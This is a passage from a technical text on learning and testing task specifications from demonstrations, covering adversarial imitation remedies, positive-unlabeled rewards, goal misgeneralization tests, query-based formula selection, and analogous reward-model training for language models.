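*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) provides the main evidence that irrelevant differences can ruin training. At first, a discriminator can recognise the learner by its failures. As the learner improves, its behaviour contains fewer clues, so the discriminator relies more on other differences, such as the lighting or the position of unrelated objects. The learner may have no control over these, so the reward stops helping it.

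Żołna and colleagues tested this with simulated robot arms, using camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. In one test, the robot had to lift a red block, and its gripper was a different colour from the one in the demonstrations. Ordinary adversarial imitation got worse, even though the researchers had randomly varied the brightness, contrast and colours of the training images. Their own method, TRAIL, did better than the human demonstrators.

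In another test, the robot's appearance was unchanged, but there were two more blocks on the table. An attempt earned one point for each step with the red block lifted, up to 200. The results table gives the best average scores in the first 12 hours of training. The ordinary method in this comparison already stopped episodes early, which is one of the two remedies described below.

| Task | Ordinary method with early stopping | TRAIL |
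|---|---|---|
| Lift the red block | about 165 | about 155 |
| Lift it with two extra blocks present | about 30 | about 180 |

The ordinary discriminator had memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. To confirm this, Żołna and colleagues started the learner's training episodes from those same positions, so that the positions no longer distinguished the learner from the expert, and the ordinary method did much better. They also recorded 25 new demonstrations. The ordinary discriminator gave the training demonstrations scores near 1 but the new ones scores below 0.5, so it classified real expert behaviour as the learner's. TRAIL's discriminator gave both sets similar scores.

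A further experiment replaced the discriminator with a rule that gave 1 to every expert frame and 0 to every learner frame, whatever the robot was doing. With the extra blocks, the learner scored less than 5 out of 200. On the simple task, it reached about half of TRAIL's score, presumably because the demonstrations were part of its training data. Perfect discrimination can therefore produce some learning, but not reliably.

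The discriminator memorised the blocks early on, before the learner performed well, so the problem can occur without the learner improving. The experiments with early stopping are better evidence that the learner's success can trigger it.

### Two remedies in TRAIL

TRAIL gives the discriminator two sets of images that it must not be able to tell apart, one from the demonstrations and one from the learner. The images should differ only in irrelevant ways. Żołna and colleagues mostly used the first ten frames of each episode, when the robot has hardly begun the task. Images of random behaviour in both settings worked about as well. If G(A, B) measures how well the discriminator separates A from B, training maximises

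G(expert, learner) − *c* · G(expert set, learner set),

where *c* is 1 if the discriminator classifies at least half of the images in the two special sets correctly, and 0 otherwise. When it recognises the source of an image from the gripper's colour or the starting positions, the second term trains it to forget the clue. Nobody has to list the irrelevant features, but someone has to choose images that contain no useful information about the task.

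The other remedy ends each episode before the learner has spent much time succeeding. The finished task then appears mostly in the demonstrations, so the discriminator can still use it to recognise the expert. In the automatic version, an episode ends once the discriminator's score has stayed above that episode's median for ten consecutive steps. Stopping according to the true task reward worked even better, which supports the idea that labelling successful runs as failures does harm. But early stopping alone failed completely on a block-insertion task, where the full method reached expert level.

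Neither remedy would help in the third round of the hazard example. The first frames of the slow and fast runs look the same, so the discriminator couldn't distinguish them and the extra term would have no effect. Early stopping could even hide the missing safety clause. If an engineer cuts off every run after six steps, the runs that cross the hazard at step 4 never reach the goal. F *goal* then rejects them, so the search doesn't need a hazard clause to exclude them.

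### Using differences between settings

Another approach keeps only the clues that work in several settings. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, add a penalty to the discriminator's loss:

loss + λ · (slope of the loss with respect to *w*, at *w* = 1)².

Here *w* is a number that multiplies the discriminator's output. If the slope is zero in every setting, making the discriminator more or less confident would not help in any of them. Suppose the demonstrators are slower than the learner in one building and faster in another. A discriminator that relies on slowness would do well in the first building and badly in the second, so the slopes would differ and the penalty would discourage relying on slowness. Avoiding the hazard would be a reliable clue in both buildings.

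The method assumes that the data come from different settings. Ovinnikov and Buhmann suggest pooling demonstrations from several sources or using learner runs from different stages of training. If every demonstrator is slow, slowness appears in the data as consistently as avoiding the hazard does, and the penalty can't distinguish the two.

The results are mixed. On a simulated four-legged robot, the penalty raised the average score from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304. On a running robot, it raised the score from 942 to 2,353, but the expert scored 9,019. The paper describes a consistent benefit in a simple navigation task, but its table doesn't support this. With two discriminator updates per round, the version without a penalty scored −22,320, better than all four versions with a penalty, which scored between −27,169 and −32,414.

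### Treating the learner's runs as unlabelled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, change the labels themselves. They treat the demonstrations as successes and the learner's runs as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Let η be the share of successes in that mixture. If L(x) is the average loss from classifying the runs in group x as failures, then

(1 − η) · L(failures) = L(all learner runs) − η · L(successes).

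Nobody knows which of the learner's runs succeeded, so the method uses the demonstrations in place of the successful runs. It can then estimate the loss on the failures without identifying them. The estimate can fall below zero, which is impossible for a real loss, so Xu and Denil limit how far it can fall.

The hazard example shows that refinement depends heavily on the demonstrations resembling the learner's successes. Suppose half of the stored runs are safe arrivals in 10 steps, the rest are failures, and η is correctly set to 0.5. A classifier gives a probability of 0.9 to runs it accepts and 0.1 to runs it rejects. Lower losses are better.

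| Runs accepted | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss | Corrected loss, limited at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any safe arrival (intended) | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Arrivals at step 12 or later | 0.11 | −0.99 | 0.05 |

The wrong classifier wins every time. Without the limit, the correction makes the problem worse. With the limit, the wrong classifier's advantage falls from about 0.55 to 0.05, so a small preference for the intended rule from another source could reverse the result.

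*Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) quotes a 2002 theorem about a rule that, much like the one in the refinement loop, accepts every known success and as few unlabelled examples as possible. With enough data, this rule has a low error rate if the known successes are a random sample of all successes and the set of candidates includes the correct one. Demonstrations by slow experts are not a random sample of all successes, because they contain no fast ones.

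In Xu and Denil's experiments, the corrected discriminator recognised all the held-out demonstrations in a block-lifting task throughout training, while the ordinary one recognised fewer and fewer. The corrected version also led to better policies on both robot-arm tasks, and still did better when the other objects on the table had different shapes in the demonstrations.

Choosing η, the assumed share of successes among the learner's runs, is harder. The discriminator classifies everything as failure if η is too low and as success if it is too high. Xu and Denil kept η at 0.5, although they acknowledge that it should rise as the learner improves. By the end of training, their discriminator classified about half of the learner's runs as successes. They take this as a sign that the discriminator works, but it also matches the value they chose for η.

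Later researchers have used the same idea with different results. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also fixes η at 0.5, while Orsini and colleagues found that 0.7 worked well on most of their tasks. They also compared ways to restrain a discriminator, and Xu and Denil's method was best only on the two tasks with human demonstrations. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) applies the limited version to recorded data for robots with many possible goals.

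Another recent approach avoids comparing the expert with the learner. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes an experiment in which the rewards for the same behaviour kept changing when researchers paused the policy's training but continued to train the discriminator. NEAR instead learns a reward from a generative model of the expert's data. This reward doesn't penalise the learner's successes just because the learner produced them, but it also can't be corrected using the learner's mistakes.

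### When to stop

The decision to stop refining should depend on two separate checks of the learner's latest runs. The first is whether they score as well as the demonstrations under the current specification. The second is whether a person who knows the task judges them to be good, or a reliable sensor detects success.

| Score under the specification | Independent judgement | Likely cause | What to do |
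|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than the demonstrations | Bad | The search for a policy failed | Improve the training before refitting |
| As high | Bad | The specification accepts a bad run | Add the run to the negatives and refit |
| As high | Good | No counterexample appeared | Stop and save this specification |
| Lower | Good | The specification is too strict | Go back to an earlier version |

In the hazard example, these rules would stop the loop after round 2. They would also stop it with F *goal* as the specification when the hazard is on the longer route, because every run is good in that case. Someone then has to change the building or the starting point to find the missing clause.

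A person can review a random sample of runs instead of watching every one. If all 20 runs in a sample are good, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If a failure would be dangerous, the reviewer needs a much larger sample or an automatic check for that failure.

Keeping a few demonstrations out of the fitting also helps. If the refitted specification rejects them, it has probably picked up accidental details of the others, and the previous version is safer. This check would have caught the memorised blocks in Żołna and colleagues' experiments, but not the slowness requirement, since the held-out demonstrations would be slow too.

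The discriminator's accuracy is a poor guide to whether to stop or continue refinement. In one of Zhu and Wang's early runs, accuracy rose to nearly 99.8 per cent within a few steps, but the robot's success rate stayed at about 25 per cent. When they weakened the discriminator so that its accuracy stayed between 70 and 80 per cent, the success rate hardly changed.

A brief rise in success during training isn't reliable evidence of a good reward. With a reward of pure random noise, Zhu and Wang saw success peak at 42 per cent. Success can also level off below what the same recordings allow. Their main run scored 68.8 per cent after 150 rounds and 66.4 per cent after 280. With the same recordings from the stronger policy, a version that trained on each batch of runs four times instead of once reached 76.6 per cent after 300 rounds.

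The definition of success has to include how an attempt ends. In the test after 150 rounds of the main run, the robot put the object on the plate at some point in 68.8 per cent of attempts, but the object was still there at the end in only 46.5 per cent. In one attempt, the robot put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away.

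## Testing a learned specification

When a refinement loop stops, the specification fits all or nearly all of the recordings, but it may still differ from what the demonstrator wanted. Four further tests can reveal a difference: reading the specification, training a new policy on it, changing the environment, and asking the demonstrator about particular runs. They are listed roughly from easiest to hardest, assuming that the engineer has a simulator and the demonstrator has little time.

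### Reading the specification

An engineer can read a short formula in minutes. It helps to list the important conditions first, then check the formula for each one. For example, an engineer who listed "avoid the obstacle" would notice that Liu and colleagues' formula for the wheeled robot omits the obstacle.

It is much harder to tell whether every run that satisfies a formula is acceptable. In *STL* (short for signal temporal logic), Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people do this by giving 62 participants 30 problems each from a capture-the-flag game on a grid. Each problem showed the starting positions and a formula that limited the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan satisfying the formula would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

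Average accuracy was 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, meaning that they guaranteed a win for blue, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. When a specification allowed blue to lose, participants called it valid significantly more often than they rejected it. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped checking once they found one winning plan.

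Some problems presented the formula as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but neither format significantly improved accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. People who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, did somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

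In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried making people work through examples before judging a specification. Participants in two of the three groups had to draw three winning runs that satisfied the specification before calling it valid, or one losing run before calling it invalid. One of these groups also got automatic feedback on whether each run satisfied the specification. The study had 55 participants. There were two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

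| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Three winning runs can't prove that a specification is valid, and drawing them may have focused people on the runs that work. One participant took a better approach by imagining a "suicidal" robot trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that a computer could find such cases automatically and show them to the reader, starting with runs that only just satisfy the formula. For "always at least 0.2 metres from the wet patch", one such run passes 0.21 metres away.

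Both studies used an artificial game and people with little practice at the task, so the percentages may not apply to engineers checking their own robots. But there is little evidence that temporal logic is interpretable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that described it as interpretable, and none had tested this on anyone but the researchers. Hurley and colleagues make the same criticism of the methods of Liu, Li, Chou and their colleagues.

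### Language models as readers

Language models can explain formulas to people who don't know temporal logic. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 written requirements into formulas and explain which phrase each part of the formula represents. But when one model writes both the formula and the explanation, an error in interpreting the requirement can appear in both. Even an accurate explanation may not be enough, since Siu and colleagues' participants did no better with English text.

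The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language models write grammatically correct temporal logic more than 90 per cent of the time. However, it found no study of open-ended tasks in which fewer than 10 per cent of the formulas had the wrong meaning. A program that checks a robot's plan against a wrong formula can report no violation even when the plan is dangerous.

Models can also be used to check a specification for mistakes. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), which concerns a different kind of specification, found that models were useful for flagging likely errors for a person to review but were not reliable enough to make the final decision.

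*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) tested how well language models judge whether recorded behaviour obeys rules about time, such as "every valid invoice must eventually be paid". Accuracy fell when the relevant events were further apart or there were more rules to check. Results were better when a model only labelled the events and a conventional program evaluated the rule as a formula. Even small models used this way matched or beat the strongest models judging alone. This method makes it easier to check a run against a formula, but it can't show that the formula is what the demonstrator wanted.

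### Training a new policy on a frozen specification

Training can find bad runs that a reader misses. The engineer stops refitting, so that the specification stays fixed, and then takes three steps:

1. Train several new policies on the specification, starting from random weights.
2. Score their runs and the demonstrations under the specification.
3. Watch the highest-scoring runs.

The final policy from the refinement loop is unsuitable for this test because a series of specifications shaped it. It may avoid a hazard only because an earlier specification penalised that hazard. The new policies should also be trained without the demonstrations and the pessimism that Wu and colleagues use to help the search, since both can hide errors in the specification.

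If the new policies score lower than the demonstrations, the engineer should improve the training first, as in the refinement loop. If they score much higher, the engineer should find out how. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, the learned rewards ranked more than 92 per cent of test pairs correctly, but the policies trained on them failed in 40 to 99 per cent of attempts.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) ran this kind of test on six grid tasks in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. They learned the reward offline, meaning entirely from existing recordings, using judgments of which of two runs was better. They then froze the reward and trained a policy on it. In three of the tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and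 stays there, calm water coincides with success, so the network can learn to reward calm water, which a policy can achieve by stopping anywhere.

One of these tasks had a row of lava with a gap in it. Policies trained with standard preference learning averaged 8.7 on the true reward over five attempts, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how often the learned reward favoured the wrong goal. A single attempt could therefore have looked fine by luck. A better test is to fit the specification several times with different random seeds and train a policy on each version. If the policies pursue different goals, the recordings probably don't determine which goal is correct.

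### Random runs and deliberate sabotage

Testing a learned specification on random runs takes less computation than training, but it can miss nearly all errors. Roy and Huang compared incorrect formulas from their learner with the intended formulas on up to 60 random trajectories each. This exposed all 44 wrong formulas when any sequence of events was possible, but only 3 of 135 in simulated environments such as a small office and a taxi grid. Increasing the number of trajectories to 300 exposed 21.

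The reason is that the wrong and intended formulas hardly ever disagreed on random behaviour. If a formula agrees with the demonstrator on *P* random trajectories, its error rate on such trajectories is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most

ln(1/δ) / *P*.

If a formula passes tests on 60 random trajectories, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is at most 5 per cent. But Roy and Huang estimated that the incorrect formulas that went undetected were wrong on at most 0.2 per cent of random trajectories. A formula with that error rate would pass all 60 tests about 89 per cent of the time.

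A pass-or-fail formula gives every passing run the same score, so there may be no single highest-scoring run. The engineer can instead ask for the passing run that takes the least time, the most time or the fewest resources, since each may reveal a different shortcut.

If the engineer suspects that a condition is missing, they can have a planner find a plan that satisfies the formula but violates that condition. This is an automated version of the "suicidal" robot. In the example with the hazard on the longer route, where the loop stopped at F *goal*, a planner given F *goal* ∧ F *hazard* would return the 13-step route across the hazard, which shows that the specification allows that route. The test needs no new recordings, but someone has to think of the condition.

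Neither method can show that a specification is too strict, and negative examples cannot either. Testing for that requires good runs that differ from the demonstrations, perhaps ones from a second worker with different habits.

### Moving the goal, the hazard or the start

Some errors have no effect until the environment changes. To find them, an engineer can list the explanations that fit the demonstrations, then change the environment so that each would lead to different behaviour. For instance, placing the goal to the robot's left shows whether it learned "reach the goal" or "never move left". If the robot usually takes a dry left corridor instead of a flooded right one, flooding the left and drying the right shows whether it is avoiding water or following its usual route.

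The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with a reward of 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. The layout varied from level to level, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The policy had learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct.

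A failure in a changed environment can therefore come from the specification or from the policy. Scoring the failed run with the specification helps show which, as with GRACE's maze agents. A CoinRun agent that misses the coin gets no reward, so the reward did not cause the failure. The engineer can also train a new policy in the changed environment, so that behavior learned in the original environment doesn't affect the result.

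The test needs a baseline, because a policy can reach the moved goal by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right got a moved coin in 59 per cent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, so the trained agent's score is little evidence that it had learned to seek the coin. The trained agent sometimes kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind the agent. A better test would put the coin where an agent running to the right is unlikely to touch it.

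Changing one feature of the test environment rules out only some explanations of an agent's behaviour. The original CoinRun results fit both running to the right and running towards a tall wall, and Langosco and colleagues needed extra experiments to favour the first. In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape, and the training reward was consistent with either.

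In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Changing how much there is of something the task needs can therefore show whether the agent has learned to treat an intermediate step as a goal.

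Engineers can also train the agent on the changed environments. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area. Engineers can't easily predict how much variation a task needs, so they should keep some changed environments out of training for a final test.

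### Choosing environments that identify a reward

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to choose environments systematically. They assume that an expert with a fixed reward will act optimally in each one. Rewards that differ only in scale or by an added constant always lead the expert to the same choices, so Amin and Singh set this ambiguity aside as representational unidentifiability. They use the term experimental unidentifiability for rewards that lead to the same choices in the environments tested so far but would lead to different choices in another.

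In their example, an agent on a grid takes the shortest path to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps another square *y* has a smaller reward. Adding walls separates the two explanations. When *x* is 11 steps away and *y* is 4, the agent goes to *y*, so *y* must be rewarding. The choice also gives a lower limit on the reward for *y*. Suppose that γ is 0.8 and that the agent stays where it arrives. Then

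0.8^4 · R(*y*) ≥ 0.8^11 · R(*x*),

which means that the reward for *y* is at least 0.8^7, or about 21 per cent, of the reward for *x*.

If the experimenter could set every transition at will, surprisingly few environments would be enough. The procedure has two stages.

- **Find the best and worst states.** Put the states in pairs and let the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other one. One environment can contain all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. With 100 states, this takes seven experiments, and finding the worst state takes another seven.
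- **Measure the others with gambles.** In each remaining state *s*, let the agent choose between staying there for ever and a gamble. The gamble leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state with probability 1 − α. If both options are equally good, then R(*s*) = α R_min + (1 − α) R_max. Each experiment halves the range of possible values of α for every state at once. Seven more are enough to find each reward to within 1 per cent of the full range.

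That makes 21 environments. For *d* states and a tolerance ε, the number grows only as log(*d*/ε). But nobody can build a storeroom where a robot leaving the shelf ends up at the desk with a probability of exactly 0.7.

Amin and Singh therefore also studied an experimenter who can choose only from a fixed collection of environments. Their method looks for the environment that would rule out the most reward functions even if the expert's response were as uninformative as possible. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could only add walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, every method they tried misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square averaged 0.27 with their method and 0.97 with the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random.

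Two environments can be enough for Cao and colleagues' theorem because it assumes the expert's choice probabilities are known. Amin and Singh's expert always takes a best action, so each choice shows only that the chosen action is at least as good as the alternatives. Twenty-five storerooms would be far too many for a worker demonstrating by remote control. An engineer is more likely to make a few changes to test particular doubts.

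This approach also can't distinguish between explanations that imply the same behavior in every available environment. If the experimenter can add walls but can't move the water, the robot's reason for avoiding a corridor may remain unclear.

### Asking the demonstrator

A person can judge a trajectory that nobody has performed. A *membership query* shows the demonstrator one trajectory and asks whether it does the task as wanted. A *preference query* shows two and asks which is better. Either kind is useful only if the specifications that still fit the demonstrations predict different answers. If one formula for the storeroom task requires delivery within forty seconds and another doesn't, a membership query could show the worker an otherwise good delivery that takes fifty.

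This is easier than reading a formula because the worker only has to judge one delivery. Siu and colleagues' participants had to consider every plan that a formula allowed.

Suppose 64 formulas fit all the recordings and one of them is the intended formula. The engineer looks for a trajectory that half of them accept. Whatever the worker answers, 32 formulas remain. Further answers leave 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, so six yes-or-no answers are enough:

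log₂ 64 = 6.

An engineer choosing among 64 candidate formulas may need as many as 63 answers if each trajectory separates just one formula from the rest. A preference query that allows "equally good" has three possible answers, so four ideal queries could be enough, since they can distinguish up to 3^4 = 81 formulas.

Roy and Huang's learner similarly compares its current formula with a rival and asks for a label on a trajectory where the two disagree. Either label eliminates one of them, along with any other formulas that don't fit it. If no such trajectory exists, the formulas are equivalent and the learner discards the rival without asking. It found a formula equivalent to the intended one in every test in which it compared all the rivals. For the longest formulas, it generated an average of 3.9 million candidates and needed about 21 labels, including those for ten initial trajectories.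 Repeatedly halving 3.9 million distinct formulas until one remained would take 22 labels, but many of the candidates were equivalent.

Stopping early was much less reliable. In one version, the learner stopped when its three highest-ranked rivals produced no question. In the simulated environments, this version succeeded in only 40 to 64 of 80 runs, depending on how it ranked the rivals. It did best when it ranked highest the rivals whose questions split the candidates most evenly.

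The teacher in these tests was a program that never made a mistake, but a worker might. A worker who answers correctly 95 per cent of the time has only about a 74 per cent chance of answering six questions correctly in a row. One wrong answer can permanently eliminate the intended formula, so it is safer to repeat important questions with slightly different trajectories. The worker's answers will also be unreliable if the replay leaves out something relevant, such as whether the floor is wet.

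Chen and colleagues used preference queries to reduce reward confusion. Their method, IMPEC, picks the recorded run whose place in a ranking would give the most information about the reward. It then finds that place by comparing the run with others already ranked. If the run ranks below B and B ranks below A, the run must also rank below A, so no query is needed to compare those two.

In the lava task, with the same number of comparisons, IMPEC raised the average true score from 8.7 to 17.7 and reduced the standard deviation from 12.8 to 2.0. Its average was higher than that of standard preference learning on all six tasks, but Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Two other methods for selecting comparisons were often no better than the standard one. All of the methods were limited to comparisons of existing recordings. If the agent never stops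 away from the goal in these recordings, no comparison can show that calm water is the wrong goal.

### When the intended formula is missing

Queries can't find a formula that isn't among the candidates. Suppose the worker wants the robot to stay off the wet floor, but none of the 64 candidate formulas mentions water. If each yes-or-no question rules out exactly half of the remaining candidates, six questions will leave one formula whatever the worker says, even if the worker answers by tossing a coin. The fact that one formula remains is therefore not evidence that the right formula was among the candidates.

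Roy and Huang tested a learner with incorrect hints. Each hint limited the search to certain formulas, and the learner looked further only if none of them fit the answers. When the hints were wrong about the type of requirement, success fell to 74 of 100 runs where any sequence of events was possible and to 43 of 80 in the simulated environments. When the same hints affected only the order in which the learner compared formulas, it succeeded every time. An engineer's guess about what the worker wants is therefore safer for ordering candidate formulas than for excluding some of them.

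After the last elimination, the engineer should test the surviving formula by asking the worker about more runs. The highest-scoring runs of a new policy and runs from changed environments are good choices because they are more likely than random runs to break a condition that nobody listed. If the worker rejects a run that the formula accepts, the language may need another predicate. If no formula fits all the answers, either the set of candidate formulas is incomplete or one of the answers was wrong.

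### Which test exposes which error

| Error | Example | Test most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A listed condition is missing | No clause about the obstacle | Read the formula |
| A shortcut satisfies the specification | Driving across the wet floor | Train a new policy and watch its best runs |
| A missing condition has no effect here | Hazard on the longer route | Plan a run that breaks it, or block the safe route |
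| Two goals coincide in this environment | "Never move left" and "reach cell 4" | Move the goal or the start |
| The policy has the wrong goal despite a correct reward | CoinRun | Move the goal, then score the failed run |
| A habit or copied threshold has become a requirement | Delivery within forty seconds | Ask about a good run that breaks it |
| The language lacks a predicate | No record of whether the floor is wet | Change that feature and ask about the resulting runs |

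## The same comparison in language-model training

Language-model developers use the same kind of comparison. The demonstrations are good answers, written by people or by a stronger model, and the negative examples are usually the learner's own answers. A *reward model*, typically a neural network that gives each answer a score, learns to score the demonstrations higher than the negative examples. Training then makes the learner more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

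A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) therefore treats the prompt and the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and a finished answer as a trajectory. An action only adds a token to the end of the text, so the learner can produce any number of negative examples without a robot or a simulator.

The two answers in a comparison usually respond to the same prompt, so the reward model can't separate them by topic the way a program could have separated the Clock app from the Calculator in GRACE's recordings. The answers can still differ in length, layout and stock phrases.

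### Learning authorship instead of quality

Sun and van der Schaar built a reward model in four steps.

1. They collected answers from GPT-4 as demonstrations, about 25,600 for a harmlessness task and 42,700 for a helpfulness task.
2. They fine-tuned a smaller model to reproduce these answers token by token. It was GPT-2 for the first task and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model for the second.
3. They sampled answers from the small model as it was before fine-tuning, and used these as negatives. The positives were answers from the fine-tuned model.
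4. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart and used its output as the reward.

To use the reward, they had the fine-tuned model write several answers to a new prompt and kept the one with the highest score. They did not repeat the steps, because alternating training takes a lot of compute and is often unstable.

Sun and van der Schaar left GPT-4's own answers out of steps 3 and 4, although those answers are the demonstrations. They did so because GPT-4 and a small model write differently in many ways unrelated to quality, such as their choice of verbs. A classifier can use the verbs to tell the two models' answers apart without measuring how good the answers are.

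| Negatives | Positives | What can separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before fine-tuning | GPT-4 | Quality and authorship |
| Fine-tuned model | GPT-4 | Mostly authorship, because the gap in quality is smaller |
| Small model before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned model (the remedy) | Whatever fine-tuning changed |
| Answer a person rejected | Answer a person preferred, from the same model | Whatever the person preferred |

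Sun and van der Schaar's graphs show that, on both tasks, the remedy gave better results than either comparison with GPT-4's answers, as scored by publicly available reward models. They also had GPT-4 compare answers selected by their reward model with ordinary answers from the fine-tuned model. The selected answers won 67.7 per cent of comparisons and lost 17.6 per cent on harmlessness, and won 93.2 per cent and lost 2.9 per cent on helpfulness. Against answers selected by a reward model trained on human preferences, their reward model's selections won more often than they lost on harmlessness (42.2 to 22.7 per cent) but lost more often than they won on helpfulness (31.8 per cent won, 38.3 per cent lost).

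These results support the remedy, but they measure overall quality, not which features the reward model uses. A direct test would change an answer's verbs or length while keeping its content the same, much as Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours of their cubes. GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers, so it may favour answers that resemble its own. The remedy can't remove every trace of style, because fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers also teaches the small model GPT-4's habits. If the small model's answers become both better and longer, the reward model can still learn to reward length.

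### Self-play fine-tuning

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, a refinement loop for text. In each round, the current model answers the prompts from the demonstrations, and a new model learns to prefer the demonstrations to those answers. The new model then generates the answers for the next round.

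SPIN has no separate reward model. The reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

r(*x*, *y*) = β log(π_new(*y*|*x*) / π_old(*y*|*x*)),

so an answer has a high reward if the new model is more likely to write it than the old one was. The number β sets the scale. Training minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(r(own answer) − r(demonstration))).

The first round started from a seven-billion-parameter model and 50,000 of these pairs, and it did about as well as training on 62,000 new preference comparisons. The second round did better on most of the tests.

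If the model eventually writes exactly as the demonstrator does, no reward function can distinguish their outputs, as with Ho and Ermon's discriminator. The loop then provides no further training signal, and the model has copied the demonstrator's mistakes and mannerisms along with the good answers.

The loop can also penalise a learner for becoming better than the demonstrator. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, show that the best possible reward model for this kind of comparison gives the score

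log(τ(*y*|*x*) / *q*(*y*|*x*)) + a constant for each prompt,

where τ is the demonstrator's probability of writing the answer and *q* is its probability among the negatives. Suppose a demonstrator answers a question correctly 80 per cent of the time.

| Correct answers among the negatives | Score of a correct answer minus score of a wrong one |
|---|---|
| 20% | +2.77 |
| 80% | 0 |
| 90% | −0.81 |

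If the learner is right 90 per cent of the time, the wrong answer gets the higher score, and further training pushes the learner back towards 80 per cent. Keeping old negatives helps for a while. If half the negatives come from earlier versions that were right 50 per cent of the time, 70 per cent of all negatives are correct answers, and a correct answer again scores 0.54 higher than a wrong one.

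Ma and colleagues kept old negatives mainly to keep the reward stable. In their experiments, half of each batch came from a store of recent answers. This improved average results by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points compared with using only fresh answers, and the reward model's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once instead of six times.

### A separate reward model

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (not the robotics paper of the same name), Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the reward model and the learner separately, alternating between the two. They always labelled the demonstrations as preferred and the learner's answers as rejected.

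One of their experiments was unusually easy to check independently. The demonstrations were 10,000 summaries by a model that other researchers had trained on human preferences, so a reward model based on those preferences already existed. Over the rounds, the learner's summaries scored higher under this independent reward model, and the learned reward model agreed more often with human judgements it had not been trained on. The learner was about a seventh of the demonstrator's size, and its summaries won 33 per cent of comparisons with the demonstrator's, up from 24 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning.

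The other experiment used a seven-billion-parameter model and UltraChat, a collection of dialogues. Zeng and colleagues tested the learned reward on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The table shows how often the reward model scored the better answer higher.

| Type of pair | Starting model | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 37% | 83% | 80% |
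| Difficult chat | 50% | 59% | 63% |
| Safety | 62% | 50% | 49% |
| Reasoning | 74% | 82% | 88% |
| Average | 56% | 68% | 70% |

The average rose, but accuracy on safety fell to chance. This is probably because UltraChat contains few examples of a model refusing a dangerous request, so refusing did little to distinguish the demonstrations. The problem resembles the missing clause about the wet floor, and a developer who looked only at the average would not notice the drop in safety accuracy.

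The results of the main experiments don't include the length or formatting of the answers. The difficult chat pairs are an indirect check, since the worse answer in some of them is superficially attractive. The reward model's improvement on the difficult pairs suggests that it relied somewhat less on appearances after the second round, although it still scored the worse answer higher in more than a third of them.

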